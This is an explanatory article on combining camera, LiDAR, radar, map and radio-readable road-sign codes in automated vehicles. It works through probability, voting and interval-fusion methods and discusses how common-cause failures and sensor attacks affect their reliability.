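# Combining Separate Sensors and Radio-Readable Codes to Make Vehicle Perception More Resilient

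## Vehicle sensors, radio-readable codes and how their readings are combined

Automated vehicles, and many ordinary cars with driver assistance, use several sources of information at once to determine what is around them. A source, or channel, is one path by which information about the road reaches the car, from the physical signal to the finished reading. Examples include light through a camera lens, laser pulses, radar echoes, a stored map, and a code that a road sign sends or reflects by radio. Engineers call combining these readings sensor fusion. They do it because no single source works everywhere, and they hope that a car with several can continue safely when one fails or someone feeds it false information.

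When a car approaches a stop sign at a junction, its camera software might classify the sign as a 45 mph speed limit while a chip on the signpost sends the car's radio reader the code for "stop". The camera error is realistic. Samuels (2017) reported on researchers who printed a stop sign that looked merely faded to people but that a computer vision system always classified as "Speed Limit 45". Braking is usually the safer response, since a needless stop tends to do less harm than running a junction, but that doesn't establish which source is right. The code might belong to a sign that the road authority took down last month, or somebody might have stuck the chip there as a prank, and braking hard for every stray code on a fast road is also dangerous. The car's designers therefore need to know how each source works, what makes it go wrong, and whether the cause of one source's error would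 have affected the other as well.

### What each source measures

A camera records the brightness and colour of the light arriving from each direction. It is the one common sensor that picks up painted words, lane markings and the colour of a traffic light. Cameras are also cheap, and *SoK* (2026), an overview of attacks on vehicle perception, gives this as the reason many automated vehicles favour them. Carmakers disagree about whether cameras alone are enough. A camera does not measure distance directly, so software has to estimate it from the geometry of the image. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of faults in a car's outward-facing sensors, lists camera problems including glare, low sun, condensation, raindrops on the lens, loss of contrast in fog, and hardware faults such as dead pixels. Recognition software can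 also mislabel a perfectly sharp picture, as happened with the "faded" stop sign.

LiDAR measures distance by timing reflected laser light. It uses many pulses to build a point cloud, a set of three-dimensional positions where the light hit something. It works in the dark because it supplies its own light. Fog, rain and snow scatter the beam, which shortens the range and thins out the points, and mud or ice on the sensor's window blocks the beam altogether. *AD²* (2026), a study of attacks on camera-based driving systems, notes that LiDAR also detects dark and mirror-like objects poorly and leaves gaps between its scanning layers. A point cloud can show the position and outline of a sign plate, but not its colours.

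Automotive radar sends out radio waves a few millimetres long and measures the distance, speed and direction of whatever reflects them. Darkness does not affect it, and bad weather affects it much less than it affects a camera or a LiDAR. Metal returns a strong echo, but wood is virtually transparent to radar, according to *AD²*. Water or dirt on the radar's cover weakens the signal. Where there are many reflective surfaces, some echoes arrive indirectly and appear as "ghost targets", objects that are not there. Rice University's *Extra ‘set of eyes’ for self-driving cars* notes that most of the signal bounces away from the vehicle, so radar can miss a pedestrian stepping out from behind a lorry.

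Ordinary radar can locate a stop sign but cannot read its face. *R-fiducial* (Bansal, Dunna and colleagues, 2022) gives two physical reasons. First, radio waves at this wavelength scatter poorly, so a small sign returns little power, and a flat metal plate acts like a mirror that sends the signal back to the car only when the signal meets it head-on. Second, the waves carry no equivalent of colour. Bansal, Dunna and colleagues argue that processing alone cannot overcome either problem. Resolution is a third obstacle. *RoS* (Nolan, Qian and Zhang, 2021) describes a radar with eight antennas that can separate two objects 3.75 centimetres apart in distance, but needs them to be 14.3 degrees apart to separate them by angle. At ten metres, that angle spans about two and a half metres, several times the width of a stop sign. Radars with more antennas have better resolution, and newer ones also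 measure height, but they still cannot detect the colour of the paint.

A stored map records where signs stand and what they show, and fog and glare do not affect it. *MobilBye* (2019), a study that fooled a commercial driver-assistance camera with false signs, suggested checking the camera against a database of signs built up through a navigation app. It also warned that the database needs an internet connection and that a false GPS signal can make the car look up the wrong place. *bAdvertisement* (2022) proposed something similar, with other drivers reporting local signs. Stored maps also go out of date, because they lack any signs installed since the last update.

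The two main forms of radio-readable code are RFID tags and radar-readable signs. An RFID tag is a small chip with an antenna that sends stored data in response to a radio reader, and a passive tag draws its power from the reader. *RF-Enhanced Road Infrastructure for Intelligent Transportation* (Suo, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes passive tags that hold a sign's identity and type, or the lane boundaries, driving direction and speed limit. A radar-readable sign is a roadside panel that reflects the car's own radar signal in a pattern that carries a code. Nolan and colleagues built one to stand just ahead of the ordinary sign. Plain radar reflectors carry no code, so a car can detect from their echo only that something is there. *A Metalens-based Bicycle Safety Reflector for Autonomous Vehicle Radars* (2026) reviews markers for lane edges, bicycles and roadside structures that mostly serve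 to strengthen the radar echo.

The usual failure is that a car passes a tag without reading it. The power reaching a passive tag falls with the square of the distance, and the returning signal falls with the fourth power, so doubling the distance leaves a sixteenth of the signal. Reader and tag must also complete a timed exchange of messages while the car goes by, and start again if noise interrupts it. In the geometry that Suo and colleagues give, an antenna with a 60-degree beam pointing sideways at a sign three metres away covers about 3.5 metres of road, which a car at 50 km/h crosses in a quarter of a second. Turning the antenna partly forward lengthens this stretch but weakens the signal. From their street tests, they concluded that such tags were good enough for keeping an inventory of signs but not for navigation at high speed. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Mobile Radio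 Frequency Identification (RFID) Traffic Signage System* (2025) reports a similar limitation in a 2019 trial in Vermont, where a survey vehicle read every tag at up to 35 mph and 30 feet but missed its goal of 60 mph and 60 feet.

### How separate two sources are

Two sources fail independently if an error in one does not make an error in the other more likely. In a common-cause failure, one event or flaw makes several sources fail together, so a car with five sources could still lose all of them at once. Adding a source helps most when it shares few causes of failure with those already on the car, and possible pairings differ a great deal in how many causes they share.

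A second camera mounted beside the first is useful if a stone cracks the first one's lens or a cable works loose. However, low sun blinds both, and if both feed the same recognition software, it will probably misread the same signs in both images.

Two different kinds of sensor share fewer causes of failure than two of the same kind, but how many they share depends on the pair. A camera and a LiDAR respond differently to darkness, but both use light and both perform worse in fog. A LiDAR's laser can also permanently damage a camera's pixels, according to Possenti and colleagues. A camera and a radar differ more in their physics, and *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes their observations as "partially independent". Wet snow can still cake over both sensors, and both usually depend on the same power supply,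 clock and computer.

Pairing a sensor with a radio code from the road authority differs from pairing two sensors, because someone chose the code rather than measuring it from the road. Stickers, fading paint and low sun can make a stop sign hard to read, but they don't affect its radio code. The sign and the code can still fail together. A lorry that flattens the post takes out both the sign and its tag, and if a crew installs the wrong sign with a matching code, the two will agree even though both are wrong.

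It also matters which of the car's sensors receives the message. Sayin, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Reliable Smart Road Signs*, treat a road sign as a transmitter, the car as a receiver and the type of sign as the message. This lets them use error-correcting codes, which add redundant symbols so that a receiver can recover the message when a limited number of symbols are damaged. But a camera reads their code, which is an infrared pattern on the face of the sign, so mud on the lens blocks both the picture and the code. Similarly, a car whose radar fails can't read a radar-readable panel. An RFID tag with its own reader is probably the most independent of the car's other sensors, but it covers the least, since no road authority can post a code for a child who steps off the kerb. *bAdvertisement* proposes using wireless messages for signs and object detection for pedestrians and other vehicles.

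### Early, mid-level and late fusion

Software in the car has to merge these readings, and it can do so at different stages. Suppose a pedestrian in a dark coat stands at the edge of the road at dusk, 20 metres ahead. The camera image contains a faint dark smear, and the radar picks up two weak echoes from the same spot.

Early fusion combines the raw data before any software has recognised an object. The program projects the two radar points onto the camera image with a calibration matrix, a set of numbers that describes how one sensor sits relative to the other. The pixels of the smear now carry a distance of 20 metres as well as a brightness, and a single neural network searches the combined data for pedestrians. The smear and the echoes together may be enough to detect the pedestrian, even if neither might have been enough alone. However, this method is sensitive to alignment. If a knock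 turns the camera by two degrees, the echoes land 70 centimetres to one side at that distance, perhaps on the wall behind the pedestrian. *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (2025) notes that radar points often lie on the ground plane, so even without a knock the software has to correct them before they are of much use.

In mid-level fusion, a separate network for each sensor turns its data into features, which are numbers that summarise patterns such as an upright edge or a small moving reflector. The software then places both sets of features on a common grid, often a plan of the ground from above. For example, the grid cell 20 metres ahead might hold camera features from a smear in the image and radar features from echoes, and further network layers use both to estimate whether a pedestrian is there. The survey *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) rates this approach as less sensitive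 to exact calibration than early fusion.

Mid-level fusion can also remove some of the independence that separate sensors provide. In the camera-radar detectors that Zhou and colleagues examined, the software commonly proposes objects from the camera image first, then keeps only the radar echoes that match a proposal. If the smear in the camera image is too faint to produce a proposal, the software discards the pedestrian's two good radar echoes, and the radar does nothing to protect that pedestrian.

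Late fusion processes each source separately and then merges the results. The camera's detector might report a pedestrian at about 18 metres with 40% confidence, and the radar's a small object at 20 metres. A rule or a statistical formula then merges the two reports. Engineers can inspect each result and can replace one sensor without rebuilding the rest. Radio codes fit most naturally into late fusion, because a message such as "stop" arrives as a finished statement with no raw data behind it. The drawback is that each detector may discard weak evidence before the merge. If the camera's detector discards everything below 50% confidence and the radar's discards weak echoes, nothing remains to merge, and the system misses a pedestrian whom early fusion might have found. *All You Need for Object Detection* notes that late fusion cannot use lower-level correlations between the sensors and depends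 heavily on the quality of each detector.

No fusion level is best in every case. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends mid-level fusion within a vehicle, late fusion for sharing results between vehicles, and an early path only where the safety case requires one. Researchers also apply these labels inconsistently. *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* mentions PointPainting, which attaches image-derived labels to LiDAR points. Some researchers class it as early fusion, while others place it between early and mid-level. Zhou and colleagues classify a network that joins camera and radar features after separate processing as late fusion, but it would count as mid-level under a stricter definition. So a system described as "late fusion" in a paper or product description doesn't necessarily produce a separate result from each source before combining them.

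### Failure and attack, silence and false readings

Safety engineers divide accidental problems into two kinds. Possenti and colleagues explain that the standard ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a broken pixel array, while ISO 21448 covers equipment that works as designed but whose design is not good enough for the situation, such as a healthy camera facing a low sun. A deliberate attack differs from both because a person chooses it. An adversarial input is an object, marking or signal designed to make a perception system err, like the printed stop sign. Spoofing means feeding a source a false signal that it accepts as real. Unlike fog, an attacker can pick out the weakest source on a particular model of car and return the next day with an improved method. An attacker can also target two sources at once. Records of how often sensors fail by accident are therefore a poor guide to how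 often they would fail under attack.

Accidents and attacks can each stop a source from delivering data or make it deliver false data, and the difference matters greatly for fusion. When a camera dies, it delivers no frames, so the software detects the failure at once and the car can fall back on its remaining sources. An unread tag is harder to interpret because the reader also receives nothing from a post with no tag. The software can tell the two apart only if another source, such as a map, shows that a tag should be there. Zhou and colleagues simulated radar attacks that removed points from the data and others that added ghost points. The ghost points are plainly false readings. The missing points resemble a lost signal, but the radar is still delivering data, and that data falsely shows an empty road.

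False readings are the harder case because they come with no warning. Zhou and colleagues point out that an attacked sensor can stay highly confident while its output is wrong. Comparing it with a second source reveals a problem but does not always show which source to distrust, as with the car at the stop sign. Zhou and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, comparing each source with the scene predicted from previous moments, since a source that suddenly departs from that prediction is more likely to be wrong. Possenti and colleagues observe that fusion methods can successfully mask a degraded sensor without identifying it.

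Adding a source that gives poor readings can make a car's perception worse. *RAF* (2026), a study of camera, LiDAR and radar fusion in bad weather, added a camera to an existing LiDAR-radar detector. Accuracy was lower with the camera in two of seven weather conditions when measured on the ground plan, and in five of the seven when measured in three dimensions. In normal weather, the camera helped consistently.

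### How researchers score perception

Most of the numbers in this field are one of two kinds of average. The first, mean average precision (mAP), scores object detection from 0 to 1, rewarding a detector for finding objects and penalising false detections. Suppose a scene contains four pedestrians and a detector makes five reports. Ranked from most to least confident, the reports are right, right, wrong, right and wrong, so one pedestrian is missed. Precision at each correct report is the share of reports so far that were correct, which here gives 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4. The missed pedestrian counts as zero, so the average over the four pedestrians is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4, or about 0.69. If the first wrong report had been ranked first instead of third, the shares would have been 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4, and the score would have dropped to 0.48 even though the detector found the same pedestrians. False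 detections therefore lower the score more when the detector ranks them above correct ones. The "mean" is the average over object types, so a detector with 0.69 for pedestrians and 0.85 for cars has an mAP of 0.77. Benchmarks differ in the details, such as how close a reported position must be to count as right.

Real scores are well below 1. Two camera-radar detectors in the blur tests by Zhou and colleagues scored 0.363 and 0.473 before any blurring. Some papers multiply scores by 100, as *RAF* does when it reports that adding LiDAR to a camera-radar detector raised its average precision in bad weather from 41.5 to 66.4.

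The other common score is mean depth error, the average gap between estimated and true distance. If four points lie at 10, 20, 30 and 40 metres and the software estimates 11, 19, 30 and 48, the errors are 1, 1, 0 and 8 metres and the mean is 2.5. Lower is better, unlike with mAP. Many papers also report the root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared error. In this example it is about 4.1 metres, higher than the mean because squaring gives the large error more weight.

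Both scores are averages over thousands of scenes, in which a missed object in an empty car park counts as much as one in the car's own lane. A detector can improve its mAP by a few hundredths and still miss a pedestrian at dusk.

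## What probability theory says about combining two or three sources

Probability theory offers a rule for deciding what a car should do when its camera and radio reader disagree at a particular junction, where an average over thousands of scenes is not enough to decide. The rule requires only a few numbers about each source. However, its simplest form assumes that the sources err independently, and fairly small departures from that assumption can change the answer a great deal.

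### Weighing the camera against the code

At the junction described earlier, the camera software reports "45 limit" and the radio code says "stop". Suppose the car has no prior reason to expect either sign, so the odds start even. Suppose also that the camera software reports "45 limit" at 98% of real limit signs and 1% of stop signs, while the radio reader receives a "stop" code at 95% of stop signs and 0.1% of limit signs. These four rates are invented, and a designer would need measured values.

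The likelihood ratio compares how probable a reading is under each of the two possibilities. For the camera it is 0.98 / 0.01, so its report favours a limit sign by 98 to 1. For the code it is 0.95 / 0.001, which favours a stop sign by 950 to 1. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the ratio for each reading. The odds of a stop sign are therefore 1 × 950 / 98, or about 9.7 to 1, which is a probability of 0.91.

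The code is stronger evidence than the camera, even though the reader recognises its sign slightly less often (95% of the time, against 98% for the camera), because a "stop" code is so rarely read where there is no stop sign. If forged tags, which a later section covers, raise the rate of these false readings from 0.1% to 1%, the code's ratio drops to 95 to 1 and the probability of a stop sign falls to 0.49.

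Whether the car should brake depends on the harm of each possible error as well as the probability of a stop sign. If running a stop sign does twenty times as much harm as stopping needlessly, the car should brake whenever that probability exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%, so it should still brake at 0.49. At that ratio, false codes would have to appear at about 19% of limit signs before the car should drive on. On a fast road the two harms may be nearly equal, and then the difference between 0.91 and 0.49 determines whether the car should brake. The prior odds also matter. If the road has twenty limit signs for every stop sign, the original 0.91 falls to 0.33. If map data give prior odds of 9 to 1 in favor of a stop sign, the forged-tag figure of 0.49 rises to 0.90.

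The same method shows how much evidence it provides when the reader gets no signal from a signpost. If every stop sign carried a tag and the reader caught 95% of them, no signal would favour a limit sign by about 20 to 1. If only one stop sign in ten had a tag, no signal would favour a limit sign by 1.1 to 1, which is almost no evidence.

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the sources err independently for a given true sign. Suppose a second camera, running the same recognition software as the first, also reads "45 limit". Software that treats the cameras as independent multiplies 98 by 98 and gets 9,604 to 1 for a limit sign. The probability of a stop sign then falls from 0.91 to 0.09, even though the second camera only repeats the first one's error and adds no information about the road. Dependence between the camera and the tag has a smaller effect. If half of the camera's misreadings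 at stop signs come from collisions that also break the tag, a working "stop" code accompanies a misreading less often, and the probability falls from 0.91 to 0.83.

### What a shared cause does

Suppose two sources each miss 1 hazard in 1,000. If they fail independently, both miss 1 hazard in a million. Now suppose that 5% of each source's misses come from a cause that affects both, such as wet snow over the front of the car. That cause alone produces 0.05 × 0.001, or 50 joint misses in a million. The remaining misses coincide by chance at a rate of 0.00095 × 0.00095, which adds 0.9 in a million. The total is about 51 in a million, so a 5% overlap makes joint failure about fifty times more likely.

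Adding a third source with the same miss rate and the same weakness to snow lowers the chance that all the sources miss at once from 50.9 to 50.0 in a million. If their misses were independent, the chance would be one in a billion. The third source removes nearly all the cases where the sources miss together by coincidence, but most joint misses happen because snow affects all of them.

A much poorer source can do better if snow does not affect it. Suppose the third source is a radio tag that the reader misses one time in ten. All three sources then fail together about 5 times in a million, a tenth as often as the two sensors alone or all three snow-prone sensors. This seems to be the best argument from probability theory for radio-readable codes, though it applies only to things a code can describe.

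Sources can also fail together without sharing a part or a bug, because some scenes are hard for all of them. Suppose 1 scene in 100 is hard, and each source misses 5% of the hazards in those scenes and 1 in 1,000 hazards overall. Even if the errors are independent within each kind of scene, two sources will both miss about 25 hazards in a million, which is 25 times what independence across all scenes would predict.

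### Evidence from independently written programs

Separate teams working on separate subsystems may still make the same mistakes. Software engineers developed N-version programming on the assumption that they would not. In this method, several teams write the same program without consulting each other, and a voter takes the majority output. The reasoning comes from hardware, where duplicate parts wear out at different times. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* cautions that this reasoning does not carry over directly to software, because a program's faults come from its design rather than wear.

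*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) directly tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a small anti-missile program, which had to decide from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor. They all worked from the same carefully checked specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests. The researchers then ran every version on the same million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a reference program that had already passed several million tests.

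Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have led to about 126 such inputs, a tenth of the number observed. The difference was about 100 standard deviations, and Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independence.

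One program from the University of Virginia failed on 71 inputs, and two programs from the University of California at Irvine also failed on all of them. For those inputs, a voter comparing the three programs' complete outputs would have had no fully correct output to choose.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs, and many came from misunderstanding the mathematics. For example, a program can decide whether three points lie on a line by checking whether the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when precision is limited. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

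The experiment covered only one problem, the programs were at most about a thousand lines long, and most of the programmers had less than a year of programming experience outside their degrees. Knight and Leveson said that the result might not extend to other programs and that it did not show N-version programming to be useless. Some of the method's proponents attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their critics had misdescribed it. Interest in the question has since revived. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that language models have made extra versions cheap, when cost used to be the major obstacle, but cheaper versions are not necessarily more independent.

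A camera and a radar differ more than two of these programs did, because they measure different things, while the programs all received identical inputs. The comparison is closer for the software that interprets the sensor data. If one team labels the training data for both detectors and leaves out people in wheelchairs, both detectors may miss them, even though one uses light and the other radio waves. So a car designer can't use the experiment to estimate how much dependence to expect, but it is good evidence against assuming zero dependence when nobody has measured it.

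### Acting on one report, on two or on a majority

Many systems follow a fixed rule, such as "brake if either source reports a hazard", instead of calculating a probability. The choice of rule trades misses against false alarms. The table assumes independent sources that each miss 1% of hazards and raise a false alarm in 1% of the moments when there is no hazard.

| Rule | Hazards missed | False alarms |
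|---|---|---|
| One source alone | 1% | 1% |
| Act if either of two reports | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Act only if both of two report | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Act if at least two of three report | 0.03% | 0.03% |

With the "either" rule, both sources must fail before the car misses a hazard, but a mistake by either one causes a false alarm. The "both" rule swaps the two figures. Two-out-of-three voting needs a third source but improves on a single source in both columns. Its miss rate is the chance that exactly two sources miss, 3 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.99, plus the chance that all three do, 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01.

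The false-alarm column matters more than it may seem to because hazards are rare. Suppose a drive consists of 10,000 moments, 100 of which contain a hazard. The "either" rule would raise about 197 false alarms per drive and miss a hazard about once in 100 drives. The "both" rule would raise about one false alarm and miss about two hazards per drive. Two-out-of-three voting would raise about three false alarms per drive and miss a hazard about once in 34 drives.

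Combining sources helps less when they can miss for the same reason. If 5% of each source's misses come from a cause common to all of them, the miss rate rises from 0.01% to 0.06% for the "either" rule and from 0.03% to 0.08% for two-out-of-three voting. Both rates are still far lower than that of a single source.

The rules also differ in what an attacker who controls one source can do. Under the "either" rule, the attacker can make the car brake by sending a false report. Under the "both" rule, the attacker can hide any hazard by withholding that source's reports. Two-out-of-three voting prevents both attacks, but the attacker can still make errors more common. If the captured source never reports, both of the others must detect a hazard, and the car misses 1.99% of hazards. If it constantly raises alarms, a false alarm from either of the others completes a majority, and the false alarm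 rate rises to 1.99%. Each rate is about 67 times higher than before the attack.

A vote also gives every source equal weight. That does no harm when the error rates are equal, as in the table, but in the stop-sign example the code carried nearly ten times as much weight as the camera. In a vote, two weak sources could override a strong one even when a likelihood calculation would have favored the strong one.

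### Can separate subsystems shorten road testing?

If independence held, it would also solve a practical problem in proving that automated cars are safe. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, argue that society will want these cars to be a thousand times safer than human drivers, who have a fatal accident about once in a million hours. That means one fatal accident in a billion hours. Showing this by driving alone would take at least a billion hours, or about 30 billion miles at 30 miles an hour. Even that would not be conclusive, because a car that averages one fatal accident in a billion hours has roughly a 37% chance of completing a billion hours with none.

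One proposed design for perception uses three subsystems, built separately on different technologies. Each decides whether the current situation is dangerous, and the car follows the majority. The vote fails only if at least two subsystems err together. Let p be the chance that one subsystem makes a given kind of dangerous error in an hour. The chance that any given pair makes that error together is at most cp², where c measures dependence and equals 1 if the subsystems are fully independent. There are three pairs, so the chance that the vote misses a danger is at most 3cp². The same bound holds for false alarms, so the chance of either failure is at most 6cp².

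If p is one in 100,000 and c is 1, the bound is 0.6 in a billion, which meets the target. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that it is enough to test each subsystem separately on roughly 100,000 hours of recorded driving. Engineers could replay the recordings after every change to the perception software instead of driving the distance again.

The result now depends on c. If 5% of each subsystem's errors come from causes common to all three, two of them err together 5 times in 10 million hours, so c is about 5,000 and the bound rises to 3 in a million. The actual error rate would be nearer 1 in a million, because the bound counts a triple failure three times, but that is still a thousand times the target. Hard scenes without any shared flaw raise c less. If half of each subsystem's errors fall in the foggiest 1% of hours, c is about 25 and the bound is 15 times the target. With p at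 one in 100,000, c must stay below about 1.7 to meet the target, so only about 7 in every million errors can have a shared cause.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues support their assumption with an argument from physics. Bad weather affects cameras but not radar, and stray metal objects affect radar but are unlikely to affect cameras. They concede that fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and LiDAR, but they expect different errors, with the camera missing real objects and the LiDAR detecting false ones in reflections from droplets. They add that if the LiDAR detected danger all around, the car would slow down, so an unnecessary emergency stop would do little harm.

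This makes a low c plausible for some pairs of sensors, but it is far from enough to establish a value of 1.7. In fog, a LiDAR and a camera can miss the same distant car. The argument from physics also leaves out shared training data, power supplies and clocks, as well as attackers who use one object to deceive several sensors. It also requires subsystems that reach their conclusions separately. The camera-radar detectors that Zhou and colleagues examined do not meet this requirement, because a camera miss causes a radar miss. The next section covers tests on recorded data that measure how heavily some fusion networks depend on one sensor.

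The proposed 100,000 hours of data would not reveal the problem either, because with 5% of errors shared, they would have only about a one-in-twenty chance of containing a joint miss. To confirm directly that c is below 1.7, engineers would have to observe an event that occurs less than twice in ten billion hours. That would take even more driving than the argument was meant to save. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion about software in general. They argued that experiments cannot justify independence at such low failure rates, and that subjective arguments for independence are too weak for engineers to take it as an axiom.

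Engineers can still learn something about c by measuring it where errors are common. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss 1% of hazards in heavy rain. In 100,000 recorded encounters, independence predicts about 10 joint misses and a 5% overlap predicts about 59, a difference that a test of that size could easily detect. The test would show whether rain is a common cause, but it would not reveal a cause that nobody thought to record. The proposal's advice to build subsystems separately on different technologies seems sound, but its estimate of how little data is enough depends on a value of c that the data cannot establish.

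### Finding the false reading

As in the stop sign example, a disagreement between two sources does not show which one is wrong. A car can work that out only with other information, such as error rates, a map or the previous second's readings. Some two-channel systems don't have to resolve the disagreement because they can switch to a safe state. Knight and Leveson describe the slat and flap controls of the Airbus A310, where two different programs run on two processors. If their outputs differ by more than a set amount, the system disconnects after a short delay, and backup procedures allow the crew to land safely. In a Swedish railway system with two programs, any disagreement turns the signals red. A car in the middle lane of a motorway has no equally safe state to switch to.

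With three sources, two that agree can outvote one that doesn't. This ordinary voting works for sign types but not for distances, because two good sensors almost never report exactly the same number. *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors* (Marzullo, 1990) gives a method for such measurements, designed for computers that control industrial processes. Each source reports an interval that should contain the true value, with a width that reflects the source's precision. The designer chooses f, the largest number of sources that might be wrong at once. At least n − f of the n sources must then be right, so the true value lies at a point contained in at least n − f intervals. The method returns the span from the lowest such point to the highest.

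Suppose a camera places a stopped car 38–46 metres ahead, a LiDAR places it at 41–43 metres, and a spoofed radar places it at 20–22 metres. Assuming at most one source is wrong, the software looks for points that lie in at least two intervals. Only 41–43 metres qualifies. The radar's interval does not overlap that range, so the software can also identify the radar as faulty. Averaging the three midpoints would give 35 metres, which is outside all three intervals.

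Without the LiDAR, the camera's interval of 38–46 metres and the radar's interval of 20–22 metres do not overlap, so one of them is wrong. Since either could be correct, the method has to accept any point that lies in at least one interval, and the result is 20–46 metres. That range is safe but almost useless, because it covers everything from an emergency stop to a comfortable one.

The guarantee holds only if no more than f sources are wrong. If a common cause also pushed the LiDAR's reading to 21–23 metres, the result would be 21–22 metres and the software would flag the camera, the only correct source, as faulty. Under Marzullo's method, as with voting, two sources that fail together in the same direction override a correct third.

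The number of sources also affects how wide the resulting interval can be. According to Marzullo, when fewer than a third of the sources can be wrong, the result is never wider than the interval of some correct source. Meeting that condition with one faulty source takes at least four sources. With three, the result can be as wide as the widest interval, which may belong to the faulty source. Once half or more can be wrong, the width has no limit, as in the example with only the camera and radar.

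Rushby (2002), in *Formal Verification of Marzullo's Sensor Fusion Interval*, used proof-checking software to confirm that the result always contains the true value when the assumption about f holds. But he generally preferred a later method by Schmid and Schossmaier, because its output changes only slightly when the readings change slightly, while Marzullo's can jump. If the radar in the example reported 46–48 metres, its interval would just touch the camera's and the result would be 41–46 metres. If the radar's interval were ten centimetres farther away, the two would no longer touch and the result would shrink to 41–43 metres. A braking controller that followed such jumps could behave erratically.

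### When an attacker controls one of the sources

The crude radar reading of 20–22 metres was easy to catch, and a competent attacker would choose a less obvious one. In *Attack-Resilient Sensor Fusion for Safety-Critical Cyber-Physical Systems*, Ivanov, Pajic and Lee analysed an attacker who knows the fusion method and controls fewer than half of the sources. The attacker tries to make the fused interval as wide as possible, so that it includes dangerous values and the system registers a possible unsafe state. The system would treat an obviously false reading as a fault and ignore it, so to stay undetected, each false interval must touch the fused result and have the expected width for that sensor.

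These constraints reduce the damage considerably. In the example, the attacker's best choice for making the stopped car seem closer is a radar reading of 36–38 metres, which just touches the camera's interval. The fused result becomes 38–43 metres, and the software flags no source. The attack moves the near edge by 3 metres, whereas the crude reading was wrong by about 20. Ivanov and colleagues prove that the fused interval is never wider than the combined widths of the two widest correct intervals, which is 10 metres here.

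Ivanov and colleagues also prove that an attacker gains more from controlling precise sensors than imprecise ones. For example, three sources might have intervals 8, 2 and 2 metres wide. If the attacker controls the 8-metre source, the two honest 2-metre intervals must overlap at the true distance, so the combined interval is at most 4 metres wide. It could be that wide even without an attack. If the attacker controls a 2-metre source, they can place its interval at one end of the honest 8-metre interval. If the other precise interval lies at the opposite end, the combined interval is 8 metres wide. Ivanov and colleagues advise designers to protect their most precise sensors first.

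The order in which sensors transmit also affects the fused result. On many vehicles, the sensors share one data bus and send their readings in fixed turns, so a compromised sensor that transmits last can read all the uncompromised sensors' values before choosing its own. Ivanov and colleagues compared sending the most precise readings first with sending them last. Neither order was better in every situation, but for every sensor combination they tried, the average fused interval was no wider with the precise readings first. For three sensors with interval widths of 5, 11 and 17 and one of them under attack, the average fused width was 10.8 with the precise readings first and 13.6 with them last. For five sensors, four with widths of 5 and one with a width of 20, and two of them under attack, the averages were 6.7 and 10.3 respectively. Changing the order requires a new schedule but no new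 hardware.

Past readings narrow the result further. If the stopped car was 41 to 43 metres away a tenth of a second ago, and the gap is closing at 9 to 11 metres per second, it must now be between 39.9 and 42.1 metres away. The software can discard any part of the new result outside that range. Ivanov and colleagues show that this never widens the fused interval, and they tested the approach on a ground robot. In later work, Park, Ivanov and colleagues allowed for sensors that occasionally give bad readings in normal use. Their method detects an attack when two sensors disagree in a way that does not fit the expected pattern of brief faults.

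None of this protects a car when the attacker controls half or more of its sources. It also helps little with signs, because "stop" and "45 limit" have no overlap to measure. For signs, the car has to use votes or likelihood ratios.

### Combining estimates when the overlap is unknown

Intervals are meant for the worst case. Most tracking software instead describes each source's estimate by a value and a variance, which is the average squared error. The usual formula for combining independent estimates weights each one by the inverse of its variance, and the combined variance is always smaller than either original variance. Two independent distance estimates with typical errors of 1 metre each combine into one with a typical error of 0.71 metres.

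If the two estimates share information, that improvement is partly or wholly false. Suppose one car tracks a cyclist and sends the position to a second car, which includes it in its own track and sends the result back. The first car then receives its own measurement as if it were independent confirmation. Forsling, Sjanic and colleagues call this "data incest" in *Decentralized Data Fusion* and note that keeping track of the common information is often impossible. Gustafsson and Hendeby write in *Safe Fusion* that the calculated confidence intervals come out too narrow as a result. If a measurement with an error of 1 metre reached the car as four separate reports, the car would calculate an error of 0.5 metres, though the real error would still be 1 metre. This is the same mistake as counting the second camera's "45 limit" twice.

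Covariance intersection is a method for combining estimates without knowing how much they have in common. As Forsling and colleagues describe it, one estimate gets a weight ω between 0 and 1, and the other gets 1 − ω. In one dimension, with variances P₁ and P₂, the combined variance P follows from 1/P = ω/P₁ + (1 − ω)/P₂. The formula for independent estimates is the same without the weights. Because the weights add up to 1, the method never counts more than one full estimate's worth of information. Two copies of a measurement with a 1-metre error correctly combine into an estimate with a 1-metre error.

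For a single distance, covariance intersection can do no better than keep the more precise estimate and ignore the other. It becomes useful when each source is more precise in a different direction. Suppose a camera locates a pedestrian to within 0.2 metres sideways but only 2 metres in distance, and a radar does the reverse. With equal weights, covariance intersection gives an error of 0.28 metres in both directions. The formula for independent sources would give 0.20 metres. The covariance intersection figure is 8 centimetres larger, but it holds however strongly the two sets of errors are correlated.

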